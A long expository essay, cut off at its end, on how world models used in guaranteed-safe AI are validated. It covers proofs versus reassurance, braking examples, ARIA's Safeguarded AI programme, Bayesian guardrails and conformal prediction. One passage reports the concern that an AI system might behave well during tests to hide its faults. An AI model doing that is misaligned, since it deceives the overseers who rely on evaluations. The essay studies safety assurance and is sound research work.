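# Guarantees and reassurance in the validation of world models

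## What world models are for, and how to tell a guarantee from reassurance

A world model is a model, written by hand or learned from data, that predicts how an environment will respond to an AI system's actions. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small-scale model of reality and try out actions on it before they act. Engineers have long written such models by hand, for example to design aircraft controllers. Learned models are trained on video, sensor recordings and logs of actions with their results, and developers want them to predict the consequences even of actions absent from the training data.

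Developers use world models to plan, and to train and test robots or vehicles where mistakes do no real damage. Any proof about what an AI system will do to the world also requires a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components for producing such proofs. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Without a world model, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it can establish that a vehicle's software sends a braking command whenever the camera reports a person, but not that the vehicle will stop in time, because that depends on the tyres and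 the road.

For example, a small driverless shuttle approaches a pedestrian crossing at 10 metres per second, and its specification requires it to stop before the line whenever somebody is on the crossing. The world model can be very simple. The stopping distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the product of tyre friction and gravity, plus the distance the shuttle covers before the brakes engage. The engineers assume a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, which is reasonable for wet asphalt, and a brake delay of at most 0.2 seconds. In the worst case, the shuttle needs 12.7 metres to brake and travels 2 metres during the delay. If the software always commands the brakes 15 metres from the line, a verifier can prove that the shuttle stops before the line for every friction value and delay in the assumed ranges.

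If the road freezes and friction drops to 0.2, the shuttle needs about 27 metres to stop and slides across the crossing, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Engineers call these two kinds of checking verification and validation. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) uses the standard definitions. Verification determines whether a computer model faithfully implements its developer's description and solves the equations accurately, regardless of how the model relates to the real world. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". Checking the shuttle's arithmetic is verification, and measuring the road in January is validation. The verifier in a guaranteed safe AI system belongs with verification in this respect, since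 it compares the system with the specification inside the model and doesn't check the model against the real world.

The same braking equation can be valid for a summer service and invalid for a winter one, so it must be validated for each intended use. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* applies this view to AI oversight. Under its principles, the duty to validate begins when a model's inferences move physical equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification, whatever the type of model.

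### Why direct comparison with reality is often unavailable

The obvious way to validate a model is to have it predict an outcome, then act and compare the result with the prediction. This works well for stopping distances, but often not for the outcomes people most want to rule out.

Some of those outcomes are too rare to measure by real-world testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If the failure rate per mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, the vehicles must drive enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles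 without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

A fleet can now drive the smaller of those distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock could not have had this kind of direct evidence. But Waymo collected it in cities where the taxis were already running, so it could not inform the decision to put them there, and the published category combines deaths with serious injuries.

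Other outcomes are too dangerous to produce on purpose. Oberkampf and colleagues list the failure of a full-scale containment building at a nuclear plant, a fire spreading through a high-rise, and a nuclear weapon in a road accident. Others lie too far in the future. Nobody can check a ten-year prediction in less than ten years, and conditions may change in the meantime. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a vehicle that has driven a million miles without trouble. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (By Kalra and Paddock's formula, "probably" here means about 63% confidence.) That could stop being true if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was tested on and those that arise in use. Dalrymple and colleagues think that powerful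 AI will itself cause such shifts.

A record of past behavior also doesn't show the results of actions nobody has taken, such as swerving in a shuttle that has always braked. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, consider an agent that plans with a world model and falls short of the best achievable return by some amount c. The loss may come from the agent's planning procedure, errors in the world model, or both. They construct a family of possible worlds, each only two steps long, in which the split between the two causes differs but the record is statistically identical, so more observation can't tell the worlds apart. They prove that any method for estimating the planner's share from the record will, in the worst case, be off by at least c/2 on average, which is no better than always guessing that the planner caused half the loss. The world model may even be exactly right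 about everything the agent has done, with all the ambiguity in the actions it never tried.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose intervening, which means trying the missing actions. This advice is hard to follow when the missing action is dangerous.

### What stands in for the missing comparison

People who cannot observe the outcome itself turn to other evidence, mostly of these kinds:

- Statisticians calibrate the model on held-out data, measuring its errors on cases kept out of training and using them to set a margin around the next prediction, as in conformal prediction.
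- A verifier proves that some property holds throughout a bounded domain, such as every friction value above 0.4.
- Modellers derive the model from physics, showing that it is a sound simplification of laws that are accurate within a known range.
- Experts audit the model and judge whether it has the causes and effects right.
- Several teams build models separately and see whether the predictions agree.
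- Human raters or software score how realistic the model's output is.
- Testers check whether simulated results correlate with real ones in the trials they are able to run.

Several of these methods were developed for simulators that engineers had built themselves and whose physics they had reason to trust. They don't have that reason to trust a learned simulator. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) describes this as an inversion, because the simulator used to be the trusted instrument and is now the unverified item under test.

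We can sort the evidence by asking whether a theorem derives a bound from stated assumptions, which quantity it bounds, and what supports those assumptions in the intended use.

When there is such a theorem, the evidence gives a *conditional guarantee*, which is a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, then this error or failure is impossible, or has at most this probability". The shuttle proof is an example. If no theorem connects the evidence to a bound on the model's error, the evidence is *reassurance*. I don't mean the word as a criticism. If an experienced brake engineer looks over the shuttle's model and finds it sensible, that is a good reason to be more confident in the model, though nobody can use her opinion to prove a bound on its error.

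A bound on a model's prediction error, a natural quantity to measure, is not by itself a bound on harm. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the model's ranking of two nearly tied actions. They also prove that a model can be as wrong as possible about what happens next and still give the exact value of every policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions), because its errors concern things that don't affect the result. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey citing 163 works, likewise holds that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors can also enter through the system's memory, its planning or the execution of its actions.

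Even a bound on bad decisions can fail to bound the rate the reader cares about. The method that Zhu and colleagues propose lets an agent adopt a new behaviour only if the predicted gain exceeds a margin for the model's error. They set the margin from earlier requests, assuming exchangeability (reordering the earlier requests and the new one would not change their joint probability). The error then exceeds the margin with probability at most α. If the estimate of the predicted gain fails with probability at most δ, the probability that the agent adopts a change that brings no gain is at most α + δ. This bound applies to all requests, including those the agent turns down. If the bound is 1% and the agent adopts only 2% of the changes it considers, half of the adopted changes could be useless or harmful without violating the theorem.

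The question about support concerns the *residual assumptions*, those a guarantee still depends on after proving and testing. For the shuttle they include the friction range, the brake delay, and the camera's ability to see a person in time. Dalrymple and colleagues make a fair case for writing such assumptions down, because every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes them explicit. But a written assumption still needs support from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues describe a vehicle trained in a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. The vehicle learns to drive too fast, yet it scores well if its developers test it in the same model.

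A good answer to one question does not imply a good answer to the other. Suppose a town buys the shuttle with its proof, but nobody has ever measured the road between November and March. A mechanic tests the shuttle one frosty morning, brakes hard, and slides over the line. He has no theorem and could not say how often this will happen, but his test is more useful than the proof for deciding whether to run a winter service. If the town then installs friction sensors along the route and keeps the shuttle in its depot whenever they read below 0.4, the proof becomes more useful than the test, because it covers every combination of friction and delay in its range, which no number of test drives could do. At first, the town lacked answers to questions that a Stanford Law School post would put to any deployer, including which real-world evidence shows that the model fits this use. Without answers,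 the post concludes, a deployment "has substituted an assumption for evidence".

### Adding the doubt to the bound

Simple probability theory shows how much an unsupported assumption can cost. Let A stand for all the assumptions holding together. Harm either occurs while A holds or occurs while A fails, so

P(harm) = P(harm and A) + P(harm and not A).

Harm combined with a failure of A cannot be more probable than a failure of A by itself. Therefore

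P(harm) ≤ P(harm and A) + P(not A).

And P(harm and A) equals P(harm given A) multiplied by P(A), which is at most 1, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given A) + P(not A).

A proof supplies the term P(harm given A), the probability of harm if the assumptions hold. Suppose it is one in a million, and a careful assessor sees a 1% chance that some assumption fails. The overall bound is then 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the proved figure. Improving the proof to one in a billion would lower the bound only from 1.0001% to 1.0000001%. Road measurements that reduced the assessor's doubt to 0.5% would cut the bound nearly in half.

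The sum is an upper bound, because it treats harm as certain whenever an assumption fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use the exact equation in *Probing the Improbable*. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that this figure is only the probability given that the report's argument is sound. If the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. With the same numbers, the upper bound would be about one in a thousand. Using the lower figure requires a reason to think that harm is unlikely even when the assumptions fail, and the proof doesn't provide one. For the shuttle, a low speed limit near schools might be such a reason.

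Ord and colleagues grant that, for ordinary probabilities, a flawed argument might overstate the risk as easily as understate it. But when the stated figure is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so practically any value that applies in the flawed case will raise the total.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They also infer from dosing errors in hospitals that a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations is not unreasonable. They distinguish three parts of an argument that can fail: its theory, its model and its calculations. A machine-checked proof removes most of the doubt about the calculations but none of the doubt about the theory or the model, which validation has to address.

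What the doubt is about also matters. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that the certification of aircraft software already rests on reasoning of this kind. Inspecting code and requirements gives certifiers confidence that the software contains no serious fault. If that confidence is 99%, the probability of completing any number of flights without a software failure is at least 99%, because software without faults never fails. The doubt is about a single fact, whether the software contains a serious fault, and does not grow with use. For the other 1%, the paper relies on experience. Test flights justify six months of flying with a small fleet, and those six months justify the next six with a larger one.

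When a doubt recurs, by contrast, the risk grows with each step. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 100,000, this gives 99% over a thousand steps and 37% over a hundred thousand. A 1% chance that the town has misjudged its road surface and a 1% chance of frost on any given morning add the same amount to the bound for one trip. Over a few years of daily service, frost is almost certain, while the chance that the town misjudged the road surface is still 1%.

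Most guarantees depend on several assumptions, and the doubts about them accumulate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares two ways of calculating overall confidence in such an argument: multiplying the confidence in each claim, or adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 1. Multiplying is exact if the claims are independent. Adding up the doubts gives a lower bound on confidence even if they are not, because the probability that at least one assumption fails never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities. In one worked fragment, multiplying gives 20% confidence and the sum of doubts gives zero. Using the sum, ten equally doubtful assumptions would each need 99.5% confidence to support 95% overall. According to the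 paper, such high confidence is likely to be extremely difficult to reach for claims about frontier AI.

A second argument can reduce the doubt left by the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But if both rely on the same survey of the road, and the flaw is in the survey, the chance stays near 1%. The assumption of independence is hard to support. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined it for programs that separate teams write to the same requirements. They concluded that, at the reliability such software needs, no experiment could justify assuming that the programs fail independently.

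## The case for proofs about an explicit, cautious model

If doubt about a model's assumptions can outweigh the assurance a proof gives, one response is to write a world model that assumes less, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. The model has to allow for everything that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will. A plan that is safe in every case the model allows is then also safe in reality.

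The case for proofs starts from dissatisfaction with testing. In a typical evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to an AI system and count the unsafe answers. Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, that an unsafe answer shows there is a problem but a clean result gives little confidence. Users will ask other questions and will connect the system to software nobody tested it with. Dalrymple would prefer a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family. Testing can't cover infinitely many conditions, so the bound has to be deduced from a model.

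Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who helped write the framework, discuss it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview. Ammann adds that an AI system might behave well during tests to hide its faults, and takes civil engineering as the example to follow. By Ammann's account, about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s fell down within ten years. Engineers today can put a bridge's chance of collapsing in that time below one in a million, and they state the assumption behind that number, such as that nobody loads the bridge with more than three tons.

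People who rely on testing also make assumptions, but they don't have to write them down. A town that trusts its shuttle after a thousand uneventful rides has never had to state a friction value that someone could dispute. Still, a written model contains only the assumptions its writers thought of. If they never considered that the shuttle might tow a trailer, the model has no trailer parameter to dispute.

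A guarantee can allow for some risk of harm. When a critic thought the framework relied on failure rates of 0%, Martinez Suñe replied that a safety specification can itself refer to probabilities. A proof might then establish that the probability of harm is at most one in a million.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if developers managed to build it. The last two columns of the table cover the questions from the previous section: whether a theorem connects the model to reality, and what supports the assumptions.

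| Level | World model | Theorem connecting it to reality | Support for the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model | None | The system's record in training and tests |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | None | The simulator's accuracy on test cases |
| 2 | A learned generator of many causal models, which developers test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that people have written | A Bayesian bound, if the true theory has some prior weight | Agreement with the human-written models |
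| 3 | Causal models, perhaps partly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | None | The experts' judgement |
| 4 | Models that a verifier has proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Yes, if the laws hold | Experiments that confirm the laws, and measurements of the particular setting |
| 5 | No explicit model, because the proof holds in all possible worlds | Not needed | Not needed for the environment |

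Level 0 has no world model, so it falls outside the definition of guaranteed safe AI. The definition alone allows the higher levels, including a neural network that nobody can read. In the programme thesis, Dalrymple sets a stricter standard that excludes black-box simulators, because teams of humans must audit any model that serves as the "root of trust" for a certificate.

A verifier can in principle prove things about a system relative to any explicit model, good or bad. Suppose three brake engineers review the shuttle's model line by line and approve it, which puts it at level 3. The proof about the shuttle is still a conditional guarantee, but its main assumption is that the model is right, and the engineers' approval gives only reassurance about that. Such reassurance may be good enough, and much ordinary engineering works this way.

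At level 4, a theorem replaces some of the experts' judgment. The formula for stopping distance follows from Newton's laws, so no engineer needs to vouch for it. But the friction of a particular road in January can't be derived from those laws. Somebody has to measure it and judge whether the measurements will still apply next week. A level 4 model therefore still depends on some assumptions of the kind that experts judged at level 3.

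A proof at level 5 would remove them because it would hold in every possible world. Such a proof is feasible for some properties of software, such as always sending a braking command after the camera reports a person, provided the computer runs the program correctly. It is not feasible for stopping distances, because some possible worlds have no friction.

### What soundness means and what it costs

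Logicians call a method of proof sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A world model used for safety proofs must be sound but can be quite incomplete. It is sound if it allows every behaviour the real system can show. Such a model, which may also allow behaviours the real system can't show, is called a *sound overapproximation*.

Modellers usually get this kind of caution from *nondeterminism*, which means listing what could happen without assigning probabilities. A probabilistic model of a car might describe its braking with a bell curve centred on 7 metres per second squared, while a nondeterministic model would give only a range, such as 6 to 8. The verifier then has to show that the plan works for every value in the range. Dalrymple wants a modelling language that combines both kinds of uncertainty, so that modellers can use probabilities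 where they have data and ranges where they don't.

The formal definition of a sound abstraction uses a map from the states of a detailed model to the states of a coarse one. For example, "14.2 metres from the line with the brakes at 80 degrees" might become "between 10 and 20 metres from the line". The coarse model is a sound abstraction if, whenever an action can take the detailed model from one state to another, the same action can take the coarse model between the corresponding coarse states. If the models involve chance, the coarse model has a set of probability distributions for the next state, which must include the distribution that the detailed model produces.

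It follows, one step at a time, that every history in the detailed model has a counterpart in the coarse one. As long as the map never assigns a collision to a coarse state that counts as safe, a proof that the coarse model contains no collisions also holds for the detailed model. But the coarse model may contain collisions that correspond to nothing in the detailed one, in which case the verifier will reject a safe plan.

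A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by between 6 and 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/16 = 25 metres at best and 400/12 = 33.3 metres at worst. If an obstacle is 35 metres away, a verifier can prove that the car stops in time. The proof holds as long as the deceleration stays within its range, even if it varies during the stop.

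A model that used the single best estimate of 7 would predict 28.6 metres. On most days that would be closer to the actual stopping distance than the worst-case figure, so the model would score better on ordinary accuracy. But a verifier relying on it would approve a gap of 30 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle whenever its deceleration was below about 6.7.

The proof for the 35-metre gap applies only while the car's deceleration stays within the assumed range. On a wet road with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. The calculation also leaves out any delay before the brakes engage. A delay of a tenth of a second would add 2 metres to the stopping distance, and the gap has only 1.7 metres to spare.

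Widening the range of decelerations in the model would fix this, but the car would soon have to keep too far away to be practical. If the model allows decelerations as low as 2 m/s², the car has to keep 100 metres away. If it allows zero, no distance is enough, so the model is certainly sound but can't be used to approve anything.

In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one sceptic argued that caution of this kind achieves little. The sceptic gave the example of code that may contain an unknown security flaw. A cautious world model would stop the AI system from running any code at all unless the model could tell flawed code from safe code, which would probably require it to be nearly as intelligent as the system it is checking. A defender answered that a world model only has to predict the variables that matter to the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge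 will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Similarly, someone can be almost certain that a randomly chosen building has a door, even if they give any particular floor plan odds of less than one in a million.

Each side has picked an example that favours it. A single range captures most of what matters in braking, so a coarse model is enough. Nobody has found a comparable range that separates flawed code from safe code. Whether busy streets or conversations are more like braking or more like code is a separate dispute.

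### When the model may be wrong at each step

Developers won't be able to prove every model sound. For a model that is only probably right, Dalrymple and colleagues offer the previous section's bound in a footnote. If the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, the chance of no error over n steps is at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 36.8% if ε is 0.001 and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

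The formula comes from the chain rule of probability. Write R₁ for the event that the model is right at the first step, R₂ for the second, and so on. Then

P(right at every step) = P(R₁) × P(R₂ given R₁) × … × P(Rₙ given R₁ to Rₙ₋₁).

If each of these factors is at least 1 − ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)^n. So ε has to bound the chance of an error at each step *given that all the earlier steps went right*, and a bound on each step's unconditional chance of error isn't enough.

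Suppose that a model makes exactly one error on every trip of a thousand steps, and that the error is equally likely to fall on any step. Each step taken by itself has an error probability of 0.001, so the formula gives a 36.8% chance of a trip without errors, when the true chance is zero. The condition fails because if the first 999 steps went right, the last is certain to go wrong. Someone who knows only the separate error rates can add them up, which gives a lower bound of 1 − nε on the chance of a trip without errors. That bound is zero in this example, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million, so using the formula when its condition fails matters less when nε is small.

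One way to deal with the condition is to build it into the system's design. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the chain rule to AI agents, using the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00 without disturbing anyone's rest. The robot's plan passes through three barriers in turn. Under its contract, each barrier guarantees a stated property with a stated probability if the environment satisfies a stated assumption. The property each barrier guarantees implies the next barrier's assumption. If each barrier works with probability 99% given that the earlier ones did, all three work with probability about 97%. However, no barrier comes before the first, so its assumption needs support from outside the chain.

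The value of ε also depends on the policy. Suppose the car's model overestimates the grip on one in every hundred patches of wet leaves and is right about everything else. During testing, the car keeps to main roads and meets wet leaves on one step in 10,000, so ε is one in a million. The developers then install a new route planner, which uses the same model but takes a short cut through a park. One step in ten is now on wet leaves, so ε rises to one in a thousand, and the bound over a thousand steps falls from 99.9% to 36.8%. The planner may even choose leafy roads more often, because the model's error makes them look faster than they are.

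The formula does not give a value for ε, which could come from a physical argument or from trials under the policy that the system will run. Trials take a long time because showing with 95% confidence that ε is no higher than one in a million requires about three million steps without an error, by the calculation for failure-free miles in the previous section. The test steps also have to resemble those the car will take in service, and if the developers change the policy afterwards, the trials may no longer be strong evidence for that bound.

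### Guarding against every plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, who also co-authored the guaranteed safe AI framework, and colleagues, proposes an oracle that keeps a collection of theories about the world instead of committing to a single model. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which expresses how plausible it is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of theories that predicted the observations well and lowers the weight of the others. Before the AI system acts, a guardrail looks for the still-plausible theory that gives the action the highest probability of harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

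For this to work, the true theory has to be among the plausible ones, and it might lose weight through a run of unlucky observations. The mathematics limits how far it can fall. Let w be the true theory's prior weight, and consider the inverse of its current weight, which starts at 1/w. If the observations really do come from the true theory, this inverse never grows on average as they arrive. A positive quantity with that property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight stays above δw for good, and at every moment

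P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory with a current weight of at least δw.

The observations can depend on one another, so the result doesn't require the same conditions to keep recurring. The value δ covers the whole run, while ε applies separately at each step. The small probabilities of harm that the guardrail tolerates for separate actions still add up. The theorem bounds the probability of harm itself, whereas most validation methods bound only a prediction error, if anything.

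The guarantee requires a great deal of caution. If w is one in a thousand and δ is 1%, the guardrail has to take account of every theory with a weight of at least one in 100,000, and there may be as many as 100,000 of them. A single theory that gives a high probability of harm is enough to block an action. The paper also has a weaker bound that avoids searching through the theories. It divides the weighted average of the harm probabilities under all the theories by δw. With the same numbers, the average would have to be below one in ten million to show that the true probability of harm is below 1%. In the online discussion of guaranteed safe AI, the sceptic asked how a system that is conservative over a million models would ever do anything, which seems a reasonable worry given these numbers.

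The main assumption is that the true theory was in the collection from the start, with some prior weight. Otherwise its weight is zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise it however much data arrive. As with the car's braking range, the truth has to lie within what the modellers allowed for. The developers also have to choose w, because the data don't determine it. If they set it too high, the guardrail may ignore the true theory when it matters, and if they set it too low, more and more far-fetched theories can block an action. The theorem also applies to exact Bayesian weights, which a neural network could only approximate.

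### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funding body set up by the British government, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme launched in 2024 on the basis of Dalrymple's thesis. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another system act only within limits that people had agreed on and a proof covered. One large team would adapt frontier AI models to write world models and find proofs. Other teams would try out the results in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

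In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting the large machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to the programme's open-source tools for modelling and proof.

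ARIA made a second change in 2026, when it cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and shifted its demonstrations to cybersecurity. Projects from the first round continue to their scheduled end. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the demonstrations were meant to show a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but the pace of progress had falsified that hypothesis.

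Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and the programme published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, Ammann writes that the programme changed its aim partly because countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

The stated reasons concern timing and politics. None is that a world model turned out to be unsound or that the proofs were too hard to find, so they are poor evidence either way on whether anybody can write a sound model of a power grid. ARIA writes that its conviction in the vision "remains unchanged", but a funder could be expected to write that.

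The change affects what we are likely to learn from the programme. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration after the pivot was a formally verified firewall. A firewall is software that people designed and can read in full, so its model leaves out much less than a model of tyres and weather would. We would therefore learn little from a successful firewall about physical systems, which remain among the programme's longer-term aims. Ammann also expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the revised programme is funding tools that help people audit those assumptions, for instance by showing them edge cases and counterexamples.

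## The case for statistical coverage

Auditing a world model or deriving it from physics requires somebody to understand it, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. But anyone can record its predictions, wait for the outcomes and measure the errors. *Conformal prediction*, which Vovk, Gammerman and others have developed since the late 1990s, turns these measurements into a guarantee about the next prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that the guarantee needs no assumptions about the model and holds with a finite number of test cases. It holds even if the model fits the data very badly, although the margin of error is then wide. If the developers replace the network with a larger one, they only have to repeat the measurements, whereas an auditor would have to start again.

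### A margin from 99 stops

Suppose the shuttle's developers replace the braking formula with a neural network that predicts the stopping distance from the speed and a camera image of the road. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The developers train the network on one set of stops and then freeze it.
2. They record n further stops, the calibration cases, and give each a score, such as the difference in metres between the actual and the predicted distance, ignoring the sign.
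3. They choose a miss rate α that they can accept, sort the scores, and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, or ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.
4. For a new stop, they report the predicted distance plus or minus that score. This range is the prediction set.

With 99 calibration stops and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres and the network predicts 13 metres for the next stop, the prediction set runs from 12.2 to 13.8 metres.

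*Coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the true outcome. The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they aren't independent, because each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

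The proof only uses ranks. Because the developers froze the network before calibrating, the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable too. Suppose no two are equal, and sort all n + 1 of them. No order is more likely than any other, so the new score is equally likely to land in each of the n + 1 places, and it lands among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). It is among the k smallest exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, which is also exactly when the prediction set contains the true outcome. Therefore

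P(the set contains the true outcome) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For the 99 stops, this gives 90/100, or exactly 90%. Ties between scores can only raise the figure. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so a wide prediction set indicates large model errors rather than an overcautious method.

The argument doesn't depend on brakes or friction. The developers can also use any score they fix in advance and get the same coverage, though a well-chosen score makes the sets narrower. Because only stopping late is dangerous for a shuttle, they might use the actual distance minus the predicted one, which would give an upper limit on the stopping distance instead of a range.

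The assumption is easy to break. If the developers calibrate in July and run the shuttle in January, the new stop is not exchangeable with the old ones. Statisticians can correct for some known shifts by weighting the calibration cases. The developers can also break the assumption by using the calibration cases to choose a model. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, somebody has two trained models and keeps whichever has the smaller error on those cases. The guarantee no longer applies, because the choice favoured a model that happened to do well on the calibration cases, and the next case played no part in that choice.

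The method also needs a minimum number of cases. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, and the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 cases for 90% coverage, 199 for 99.5%, and 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million. Conformal prediction therefore has the same problem that Kalra and Paddock found with test driving, since any distribution-free bound on very rare errors requires a very large number of cases.

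### The average over situations

The 90% is an average over all the situations the shuttle meets, which statisticians call *marginal coverage*. Suppose 5% of stops, in calibration and in service, are on frost. Coverage could then be 94% on the other stops and only 14% on frost, because 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%. The guarantee would hold, but it would be of little use to anyone on the crossing in frost. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25.

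A pedestrian would prefer *conditional coverage*, meaning coverage of at least 90% for each combination of speed and road image. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules this out. If the inputs vary continuously, any method that achieves conditional coverage for every distribution of the data must produce prediction sets of infinite expected length at almost every input.

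To see why, suppose a method has 90% conditional coverage in every possible world. For any input x, we can construct a second world that differs from the real one only in that, with some tiny probability, x turns up and the shuttle takes an absurd 500 metres to stop. In that world, the method's prediction set for x must include 500 metres at least 90% of the time. But if the added probability is small enough, the calibration data will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method must include 500 metres almost as often in the real one. The same argument applies to every other distance. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this happens however smooth the real distribution is, so a method can't keep narrow sets for well-behaved data and use infinite ones only for difficult data.

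Barber and colleagues then try a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to aim for overall coverage of 1 − αδ, because if a group of that size had a miss rate above α, its misses alone would push the overall miss rate above αδ. To get 90% coverage in every group that accounts for at least 5% of stops, the shuttle's developers would need 99.5% overall. With 199 calibration stops, they would have to use the largest error among them as the margin for every stop, frosty or not. The paper's main theorem is that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this, judged by the expected length of its sets.

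Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee holds within groups named in advance, such as frosty and frost-free stops, if the developers calibrate separately on each. The developers need at least nine frosty stops for 90% coverage on frost, and the shuttle has to identify which group it is in before it predicts. This protects only the groups that somebody thought of, and a written model has the same weakness. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites several other relaxations, including one by Zhang and Candès that gets approximately conditional coverage by assuming that the scores come from a mixture of distributions.

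### The average over calibration samples

The proof also averages over the calibration cases. If many towns each calibrate the same shuttle on 99 of their own stops, their average coverage is at least 90%. But a town that happened to record unusually easy stops will get too small a margin and keep using it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if all the stops are independent draws from one distribution and there are no ties, coverage varies from town to town according to a Beta distribution. Here its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so about 6% of the towns would have coverage below 85%. With 999 stops per town, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. A town can also be more cautious by using the 95th smallest of its 99 errors as its margin instead of the 90th. It can then be more than 95% confident that its own coverage is at least 90%.

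This requires the stops to be independent, not just exchangeable. The reason is easiest to see in an older, simpler kind of bound.

### What a clean record supports

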